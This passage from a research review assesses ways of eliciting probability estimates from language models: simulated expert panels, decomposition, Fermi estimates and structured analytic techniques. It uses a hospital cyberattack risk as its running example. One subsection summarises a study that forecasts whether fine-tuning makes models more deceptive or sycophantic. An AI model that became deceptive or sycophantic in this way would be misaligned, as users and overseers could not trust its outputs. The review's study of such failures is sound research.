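Human experts also moved towards the panel's average in the same study, though less than Opus 4.1 did. A measure of the spread within panels fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the experts and from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1 started with hardly any spread, at 0.10, and ended at 0.08. The models cited the panel's average or other feedback in roughly half all their written reasons, compared with 0.6% for the experts. Since only the second round had feedback to cite, the models must have mentioned it almost every time in that round.

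The panelists' own ranges were also an unreliable guide to uncertainty. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between base models, not from the final spread.

Personas had little effect on the combined answer. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security experts with five identical "superforecasters", the malware estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. This casts doubt on designs that get all their variety from personas. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, from futurist to macroeconomist, all played by GPT-4o-mini. It credits this variety with making the forecasts more accurate, but 50 roles on one model probably provide much less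 independent information than 50 people would.

In *AI-Delphi*, Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues (2025) propose three kinds of panel: imitations of famous thinkers, invented professionals, and different base models. They tested the imitations, and one of the people imitated agreed with 85% of the answers ChatGPT had given in his name. This shows how well ChatGPT imitated one person, not whether his forecasts are right. They also say a panel has reached consensus when its answers stop changing between rounds, but copies of one model can meet that standard just by following the average.

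Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, propose another way to make panel members differ: giving them different evidence. In Schneider and Schramm's experiment, however, extra information had no effect on accuracy, and deliberation produced a statistically significant gain only when different models all had the same information. Using several base models has clearer support, because they differ more to begin with.

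### Panels that combine people and AI

Some designs keep human experts on the panel and give the AI a supporting role. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with small groups of senior experts and a human facilitator. They asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines, on subjects such as insomnia and concussion, using only public evidence that predated each one. It matched 95% of the conclusions. On 20 questions about insomnia, it also agreed in direction with six newly recruited clinicians 95% of the time.

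Gemini may have drawn on the panels' published conclusions despite the restriction on sources. Its training came after these panels had reported, and an instruction to use only certain documents can't remove what a model has already learned. The match with the new clinicians avoids part of this problem, but those clinicians could also have known the published consensus.

In the last stage, six senior experts and Gemini answered 143 questions about endurance training, and another six experts and Gemini answered 159 about strength and mixed training. The experts reached consensus on more than 90% of the questions. There was only one round, although Delphi studies normally have several, and the definition of consensus was generous. Experts who gave different ratings could still count as agreeing if their reasons showed that each rating was right under different conditions, and the facilitator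 decided such cases. This definition captures agreement that a bare percentage would miss, since "yes, for beginners" and "no, for athletes" are compatible, but it makes the 90% hard to compare with consensus rates in other studies.

In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello and colleagues (2026) used AI only to revise statements rated by a human panel. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups, who rated 28 statements about RNA medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of a group agreed with it. For one group, human reviewers rewrote the statements that failed. For the other, an AI system read the comments, retrieved passages from a collection of documents and drafted revisions, which two researchers checked.

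| Revised by | Passed in round one | Passed in round two | Failed statements rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 6 of 8 |
| AI, with human checks | 13 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 11 of 15 |

By these totals, the AI system rescued 73% of the failed statements and the human reviewers 75%, so the two did about equally well, although Nello and colleagues conclude that the AI system rescued a greater proportion. The pass rate rose more in the AI group because its members had been more critical from the start and left more statements to rescue. The study didn't measure how long the reviewers spent, so it can't show that AI saved time.

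A higher pass rate doesn't mean the statements became more accurate. Agreement can rise because a revision adds good evidence, or because it removes a claim that some members rightly disputed. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". Consensus may be what the users of a medical guideline need, but the official needs to know how likely the attack is.

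The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from forecasts with known outcomes. Nello and colleagues summarise DeLLMphi, a 2025 system by Williams and colleagues in which several models receive different examples of superforecasters' work and revise their forecasts after feedback from a mediator. On part of ForecastBench, DeLLMphi beat other arrangements of language models and closed about a quarter of the gap between the public and superforecasters. Nello and colleagues credit variety, mediation and repeated rounds together, so it is unclear how much the rounds contributed.

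The official's staff could measure that contribution on resolved questions. They would save the median of the first-round forecasts, run the mediator and the second round, and compare the two rounds' Brier scores. A control group that reconsiders without seeing the summary would show whether any gain came from the feedback or just from answering twice.

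## Breaking a question into parts

Every chat and panel so far has estimated the hospital's risk as a single number. The official could instead ask how likely criminals are to try, how likely they are to get in and what they could do once inside, then combine the answers into an overall estimate. Splitting a question this way is called decomposition. It can replace one hard guess with several easier ones, but every extra part is another chance to make a mistake.

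### Three forms

A chain of conditional probabilities suits an event that needs several things to happen. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

*P*(*A* and *B* and *C*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*) × *P*(*C* | *A* and *B*).

Suppose there is a 40% chance that criminals try to break into the hospital this year, a 20% chance that they get in if they try, and a 50% chance that they lock its main systems once they are in. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 4%.

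A sum over scenarios suits an event whose chance depends on something unknown. If the scenarios *B* cover every possibility and don't overlap,

*P*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*A* | *B*) × *P*(*B*).

Suppose criminal activity against hospitals might fall, hold steady or rise, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the hospital's risk in those cases is 1%, 3% and 8%. The overall risk is the average of the three risks, weighted by the probability of each case: 0.2 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% + 0.3 × 8% = 4.1%. Potash's consistency test, described earlier, uses the same rule. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) applies it to quantities, using an average for each scenario where this example uses a risk.

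A Fermi estimate approximates a hard-to-measure quantity by multiplying rough figures. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) gives the example of how far the oceans would rise if the ice caps melted. In contests, an answer gets full marks if it has the right order of magnitude. For the hospital, suppose 50 criminal groups each carry out 100 successful attacks a year on American organisations, and 2% of the victims are hospitals. That makes 100 hospitals a year out of about 4,500, or 2.2%.

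### Errors that multiply

Suppose an event needs five steps, each with a true probability of 0.9, so the event's true probability is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If a model estimates 0.8 for each step, multiplying gives 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Underestimating each step by 11% therefore makes the final estimate 45% too low.

Errors in different directions partly cancel, so the damage depends on how strongly they are correlated. If each of *n* factors has a typical error of *s* on a logarithmic scale, and any two errors have correlation *c*, the typical error of the product is

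*s*√(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]).

The table applies this to five factors, each typically off by a factor of 2.

| Correlation between errors | Product is typically off by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 32 |

If a direct guess is typically off by a factor of 10, splitting the question into five parts helps only when the correlation between the parts' errors is below about 0.3. The correlation could easily be higher than that when one model answers all five parts, because a general tendency to guess high or low would affect every part.

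A chain can also leave out a pathway. The 4% above covers only criminals who break into the hospital's own network. If they have a separate 2% chance of getting in through a supplier, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 = 5.9%. The official can't correct this omission by refining the three steps already in the chain.

Another common mistake is to treat related events as independent. Suppose two defences each fail 20% of the time. If they were independent, both would fail 4% of the time. But if the same overstretched team maintains both, the second might fail in 60% of the cases where the first does, and both would then fail 12% of the time. To avoid this mistake, the person asking has to ask how likely the second defence is to fail given that the first has failed.

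Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* that a model choosing how to divide a question may skip a necessary part or add an irrelevant one. They also warn that mistakes in early steps can carry over into later ones.

### When splitting helps people

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, write that for decomposition to succeed, the whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not be strongly correlated. They tested decomposition with 280 people and ten quantities, randomly assigning people to estimate either the whole or a set of parts chosen by the researchers. The table shows the average error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the truth or the reverse, whichever is larger, so a perfect answer scores 1.

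| Quantity | True value | Estimated whole | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
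| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting the question into parts helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. It failed on the immigrants question because people were as unsure about each part as about the whole.

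MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for large quantities, but their figure of 19.78 is the median difference between the two columns. Dividing one column by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large.

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Denniston and Gordon describe an earlier experiment with 151 people, which also found that splitting a question helped most where people knew little. The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends the method mainly for very uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in unfamiliar units.

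### Fermi estimates by models

Language models have the same trouble with large numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 529 Fermi questions to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate those above it. Individual models came within a factor of about three of the correct answer on only 12% to 34% of the questions.

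Prompts that led the models through the problem factor by factor reduced the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude, or about 1.6-fold. The original prompt had the models answer before reasoning, so part of the gain may come from reasoning first rather than from working through the factors.

A stricter version, in which the models only listed the factors and a program multiplied them, raised the error by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič explain that the errors came from bad factors, not from arithmetic, and a product of several wrong factors can be further from the truth than one wrong guess. A model that does its own multiplication can also revise an absurd total, which the program could not do.

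A plausible total is weak evidence that the parts behind it are sound. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), which introduced these questions as a test for AI, gives an example in which an early model got nearly the right answer from a meaningless breakdown of the question. In another example, the model broke the question down correctly but chose such poor values that its answer was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

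### Scenarios that don't add up

The probabilities in a sum over scenarios must add up to 1, but the ones models give often don't. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), exactly one of three labels applied, and a system called Jev judged each label in a separate question. Its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, while those of Qwen3.8-27B added up to 0.71. If errors of that size were spread evenly over the scenarios, the official's 4.1% would become 4.7% or 2.9%.

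Dividing probabilities by their total makes them sum to 1, but it does not necessarily make the forecast more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search for evidence and forecast each question along with several related ones, such as its opposite and a full set of alternatives. They then trained a small model to read these forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts together. The table shows the change in Brier score on 1,587 test questions.

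| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, reading forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Trained model, reading forecasts only | −2.7% |
| Average of ten runs on the original question | −6.6% |
| Arithmetic adjustment to make the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% |

Most of the gain disappeared when the trained model could not see the reasoning. If forecasts are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but someone has to look at the reasons to find out which. The official's staff could do this by hand for three scenarios.

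### Splitting factual questions

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition on questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The parts of that question are the founding members, their capitals, and which capital is furthest north. The team checked every decomposition by hand, so a bad split could not explain a wrong answer.

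Nine models answered 1,433 questions from six tests without access to documents. They answered each question directly, then with all the sub-questions in one prompt, and then with each sub-question in a separate call that did not show the original question. The table gives simple averages over the six tests for five of the models.

| Model | Direct accuracy, % | Change with sub-questions together, points | Change with separate calls, points |
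|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Splitting a question into parts helped the weaker models considerably but did not help the stronger ones, which did worse when each part went in a separate call. The stronger models probably already split such questions without being told to. Splitting can't supply a fact that a model lacks, such as the name of a capital city.

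The split answers were still useful for finding errors. Madhwal and colleagues had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the direct and split answers disagreed. They scored this method by AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). For GPT-5.1, disagreement with the version that kept the sub-questions together averaged 0.73 over the six tests, against 0.67 for asking "Are you sure?". For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0.79 and 0.65.

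The check used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and it misses any error that the model makes in both answers. When the strongest models' two answers disagreed, both were wrong in 67% of cases, so a disagreement is a reason to look for evidence rather than switch to the split answer. For the hospital, if the direct estimate were 12% and the chain gave 4%, the official's staff would know to look for a problem before averaging the two.

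### Sub-questions in a forecasting pipeline

A forecaster can also use sub-questions as research, without a formula to combine the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested this on 500 questions about events in late 2025. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each main question. GPT-5 agents researched and forecast the sub-questions without seeing the main question. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast from their work and the original research.

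Adding sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the team repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions did better 94.4% of the time, just short of the usual standard for a reliable difference.

The gain came entirely from better calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while the score for separating likely from unlikely events worsened slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions seem to have made the probabilities more realistic without improving the model's predictions of which events would happen.

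The experiment can't show that splitting caused the improvement. Answering the sub-questions involved extra research, most of it done two days later, and no control group spent the same effort on the main question. The team also didn't test whether hiding the main question helped. Hiding it stops the agents from shaping their answers to fit a conclusion, but it can also keep them from noticing what matters. To address this, the prompt required every sub-question to include all the background its answerer would need.

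### Naming the deciding facts in advance

As suggested in an earlier section, the official could first ask the model which facts about a hospital's defences matter most. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can identify such facts. It defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree, and whose answer could change the conclusion.

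Their main test used 59 American college basketball games. A small GPT-5.4 model used a fixed set of scouting reports to forecast each game nine times and to predict the cruxes. The researchers then identified the actual cruxes by comparing the forecasts in pairs. For one game, the model predicted that the result might depend on free throws, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game.

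The team took up to 25 cruxes from each list and used software to group the ones that the same answer would settle. Only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels "predicted" and "actual" were shuffled at random. On 15 questions from Metaculus, 39.9% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with 70.9% expected from shuffling. However, on those questions the model had to predict the cruxes without the web searches that its forecasts used.

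Reber and colleagues describe this as worse than a random shuffle. The shuffle gives the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool, so a lower figure means only that the lists differ, not that the predictions are worse than useless. When the team asked for more specific cruxes, the shortfall shrank by about a third. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to the shuffle, with an overlap of 18.8% against 25.1%, but still missed many of the other cruxes.

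The fact on which the forecasts disagree is also not always the one that matters most. All nine forecasts might share a false assumption, and comparing them would not reveal it. Asking the model beforehand is still an easy way to start a list of facts to check. The official's staff should then collect several independent forecasts, compare their reasons and look up the facts on which they differ.

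### A trained rule for combining the parts

The clearest evidence on how to combine parts comes from a forecasting problem in AI safety. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model misbehave in ways its developers did not intend. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a forecaster could predict such misbehavior from the training data. Each question was whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make one type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, clearly more common on a multiple-choice test.

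Their decomposed forecaster uses four signals:

- how often this type of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards it, as rated by language models that inspect the data
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any type of failure
- how often the model already failed in this way before fine-tuning

A logistic regression then multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of the failure. The team fitted the weights to known outcomes from 12 weaker models, then tested the forecaster on 426 cases with five stronger models and new datasets.

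| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Four signals, combined by the trained rule | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| Four signals, combined by GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | – |

Here AUROC is the chance that a case where the failure appeared gets a higher forecast than one where it didn't. With the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the trained rule, and the difference is within the margin of error. But its probabilities were poor. The failure appeared in about 22% of cases, so answering 22% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.17, better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.206. The signals were enough to rank the cases well, but the calibrated probabilities came from the trained rule.

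The comparison with direct questions is harder to interpret because the four signals contain information that the other models lacked. Those models saw 100 training examples and no failure rates from earlier runs, while the agent that inspected the data could search all 1,000 examples. Some of the rise in AUROC therefore comes from better evidence rather than from splitting the question.

A trained rule also needs outcomes to learn from. In this study, accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 training cases. The official has no record of outcomes at similar hospitals, so any weights would be guesses.

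### When the cost is worth paying

The case for splitting the hospital question is mixed. People and models find extreme numbers hardest to estimate, and a risk of a few percent is not extreme. There is also already a rate for the whole event, about 0.6% a year between 2016 and 2021. Splitting the question into five steps would replace that rate with five unsupported guesses, while adjusting the rate for this hospital would take fewer.

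Splitting a question is worthwhile when it turns a guess into something the staff can look up. For example, they can find out whether the old scanners share a network with patient records, which removes one uncertainty from the estimate. Splitting also helps when good records exist for the parts of an event but not for the whole, or when different people know about different parts. If the same model would guess every part from the same two pages, the official gets little except a second estimate to compare with the direct one. That comparison may still justify a few extra model calls when the decision is important.

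## Structured analytic techniques and reasoning instructions

Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones, while other instructions keep it whole and specify how the model should reason about it, for example by listing rival explanations, starting from a base rate or arguing the opposite case. Many of these instructions come from intelligence agencies, which use the term "structured analytic techniques" for step-by-step reasoning procedures that produce a written record. The official could add one to a prompt in a few sentences, so if they worked they would be among the easiest ways to improve an estimate.

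### Origins and aims

Richards Heuer and Jack Davis of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) introduced some of the best-known structured analytic techniques. As Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), the techniques were optional for analysts until two intelligence failures, one before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the other before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A 2004 law then required US agencies to use such techniques, and other Western countries made similar reforms.

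Four of them come up often in work with language models:

- The analysis of competing hypotheses compares all the evidence with several explanations at once. Its target is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a favoured explanation and discount the rest.
- A key assumptions check lists what a judgment takes for granted, such as that the hospital's backups work, and asks whether each item is true.
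- In devil's advocacy, someone argues the strongest case against the prevailing view, so that a group doesn't settle on it too early.
- In a premortem, people imagine that their plan or forecast has already failed and explain how. This is meant to reduce overconfidence.

### The competing-hypotheses matrix

Suppose the hospital's patient records stop opening one morning, and the official has to judge whether criminals have attacked or a software update has gone wrong. The analysis of competing hypotheses has eight steps:

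1. List the possible explanations.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Mark each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the rows that don't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up only the negative marks in each column. The explanation with the total closest to zero ranks first.
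6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few pieces of evidence.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine them.

Now suppose that the two explanations start out equally likely and the official has two pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability if attack | Probability if bad update | Mark for attack | Mark for bad update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can't open the records | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1 | +1 |
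| Only one floor has the problem | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1 | −1 |

Each column has one negative mark, so the result is a tie. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, clearly favours the bad update. If the two facts are independent under each explanation, their joint probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in an attack and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 after a bad update. Dividing each by the total of 0.33 gives a 27% chance of an attack and a 73% chance of a bad update.

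The marks don't show that the second piece of evidence is three times as likely after a bad update. Each row has the same mark in every column, so an analyst who followed step 4 would delete both rows and have no evidence left. A more careful analyst might mark the second row −2 and −1, which would rank the bad update first but still not show how much more likely it was.

The matrix also leaves out base rates. If nine in ten such failures come from bad updates, the chance of an attack falls from 27% to 4%, but the marks stay the same.

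Ignoring the positive marks can reverse the ranking of two hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues give the example of one hypothesis with marks of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 and another with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher when only negative marks are counted, with a score of −1 against −2. But if the marks from −2 to 2 stand for probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the evidence is 2.5 times as likely under the first hypothesis. The first would then have a 71% chance of being right if the two were equally likely before the evidence.

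Mandel and colleagues suggest that the rule about negative marks may come from misusing the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a single piece of evidence can rarely disprove a claim about a particular event, such as why the hospital's records wouldn't open.

### Trials with intelligence analysts

Mandel's team tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half were first trained in the technique and had to use it, while the rest received no training in it and could work as they liked. All the analysts judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in each. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities as 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

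Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work, so the two papers report a single experiment. The table combines their results.

| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities, percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
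| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the traits | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 80% | 19% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

The gaps in average error and in the total could both be due to chance. The technique helped analysts see which traits were useful, but those who saw this best were hardly more accurate than the rest of their group. The neglect of tribe sizes and the tied rankings are to be expected from a method that omits base rates and reduces probabilities to a few marks.

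Most of the trained analysts didn't follow the method exactly. Only 5 of the 25 counted just the negative marks, while 19 added up positive and negative marks, which makes better use of the evidence. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an agency teaching the technique, which may differ from the effect of analysts following every step.

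Simple arithmetic improved the answers much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, for example by changing 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5. The average of all 50 analysts beat that, but a typical analyst did not, even after the adjustment.

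Other trials have also found little benefit. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which resembles real intelligence work more than exact percentages do. The technique did not make their probabilities more coherent. Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith, in which the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In a 2008 trial with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that the technique reduced confirmation bias in novices but not in people with analysis experience, who showed less of it to begin with.

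### The case for the techniques

The US government's handbook for analysts calls the method highly effective when analysts have a lot of data to absorb, but cites no evidence. A 2017 review by Coulthart described the method's evidence base as highly credible. Mandel and colleagues dispute this because the trials were small, often lacked a proper control group and rarely measured accuracy.

Mandel's team found no clear evidence that the technique helped analysts rank explanations. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was 0.29 with the technique and 0.24 without it, a difference well within chance. This bears on another possible defense of the technique, that the matrix is meant to rank explanations and not to produce exact probabilities.

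A better objection is that the tribe problem was too simple, because real analysts have to think of the explanations themselves and find the evidence among many irrelevant reports. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a simple problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. But their task supplied all four explanations, so it could not test whether the technique helps people think of explanations they would have missed, which may be its most useful function.

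Heuer argued that the matrix helps groups understand why they disagree. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence either way. The one study they cite on this point had no comparison group, because all nine groups used a version of the technique. They also doubt that the technique makes an analyst's reasoning easier to audit, since the trained analysts applied their own scoring rules less consistently than the others did.

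The problem the technique is meant to solve may also be smaller than its designers assumed. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami and others, 2024) notes that British analysts showed little confirmation bias in the tribe experiment even without the technique. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that agencies adopted such methods because respected insiders recommended them, not because anyone had tested them.

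Even less research has tested whether the other techniques improve accuracy, although one related to devil's advocacy has some support. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. As intended, this made people less inclined to dismiss evidence against their views, but reducing a bias doesn't guarantee a more accurate probability.

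### Models that use the techniques to generate hypotheses

None of this shows how the techniques would work with language models, which can fill in a large matrix without getting tired or skipping steps. The broadest test so far is the benchmark in *Before the Action* (July 2026). Zhong, Jiang and colleagues took 988 cases from documents such as research papers, company filings and accident reports, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to suggest hypotheses worth investigating.

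Each model did this twice. Once it answered directly, and once it could choose from a library of 12 techniques, including the analysis of competing hypotheses and structured brainstorming, and use the output of each as input for the next. A language model then compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair once in each order, and software converted its judgments into chess-style ratings.

The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, and the average change was almost zero. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, and its share of wins rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 points, and its share fell from 72% to 57%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed.

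The averages differ more clearly by subject:

| Subject | Average change in rating over the 15 models |
|---|---|
| Biomedical science | −34 |
| Social science | −25 |
| Machine learning | −17 |
| Computer system failures | +13 |
| Financial analysis | +24 |
| Accident investigation | +38 |

Models submitted a single hypothesis in the three scientific subjects but could submit several in the other three, so techniques that produce alternatives had more room to help there. Even in those subjects, some models considered many possibilities but left most of them out of the final answer. Zhong and colleagues call this candidate compression. The techniques also gave the models several passes at each case, compared with one for the direct answer, so some of the gains may come from the extra passes.

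The judge rated the analyses on qualities such as breadth, use of the evidence and usefulness for further investigation, but didn't check which hypotheses were true. Its ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts. On accident investigations, it rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's hypotheses above those taken from the official reports. A list of hypotheses can deserve that rating for its breadth alone, so the rating isn't evidence that the model found the right cause.

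### Evidence spread over many documents

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring accuracy because it used training exercises with known solutions. Each exercise consists of 41 to 111 short reports, many of them irrelevant, with a fictional terrorist plot hidden among them. The team had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the reports, both directly and with software that condensed each report and linked related ones in a tree of evidence.

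The software improved the sorting of relevant from irrelevant reports. On one exercise, it scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for a standard method of grouping similar documents. But the models mostly summarised what the reports stated. They described a container ship called the Holland Queen but did not suggest that it might be carrying dangerous cargo, which was part of the solution.

GPT-4 also rated the finished accounts from 1 to 7. In the largest exercise, the version with the evidence tree scored 2 for both relevance and coverage, but 5 for thoughtfulness. Measures of how much an account's wording overlapped with the solution's were no more reliable. On one measure, an account of one plot matched the solution to a different plot almost as well as it matched the solution to its own.

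These models are now old, and Yousuf and colleagues saw substantial improvement in early trials of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Some newer work in this area doesn't measure accuracy. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that helps an analyst compare two competing judgments against a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it through worked scenarios and expert feedback, which can show that people find it useful but not that it improves their conclusions.

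### Reasoning instructions in forecasts

Forecasts allow a direct test of accuracy. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, turned the habits of good human forecasters into step-by-step procedures for PaLM 2, an early Google model. They used questions from a prediction market among Google employees. The scores in the second column give equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't.

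| Procedure | Brier score | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.122 | 0.196 |
| Arguments on both sides | 0.155 | 0.216 |
| Base rate first | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Split into smaller events | 0.190 | 0.205 |

The plain question scored best, but partly because PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities to whatever it was asked about, and only about a quarter of the events happened. Its forecasts averaged 25% for the original events, but when Pratt and colleagues asked about the opposite events, its answers implied an average of 40% for the originals. Asking for reasons before the forecast raised the probabilities, which hurt the score because most of the events didn't happen. With equal weights the differences shrink, except for the base-rate procedure, which does slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

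Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They tested 38 prompts, a plain request for a probability and 37 versions with an added or altered instruction, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. With each prompt, the models answered 100 yes-or-no questions without web search. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23.

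The table shows the estimated effect of some of the instructions compared with the plain request. A negative number means a better forecast.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Premortem, imagining both outcomes | −0.008 |
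| Review the reasoning for mistakes | −0.004 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Start with a prior and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. On its own, the result for the first instruction has a *p*-value of about 0.01, but after correction for testing 37 instructions it is 0.13. (The paper's table seems to apply the correction twice, which gives 0.77, but the conclusion is the same.)

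A simpler analysis, which treated answers to the same question as unrelated, favoured three instructions even after correction: the two about similar cases and one to state a general principle before answering. Schoenegger and colleagues treat this as a weak sign that base rates help.

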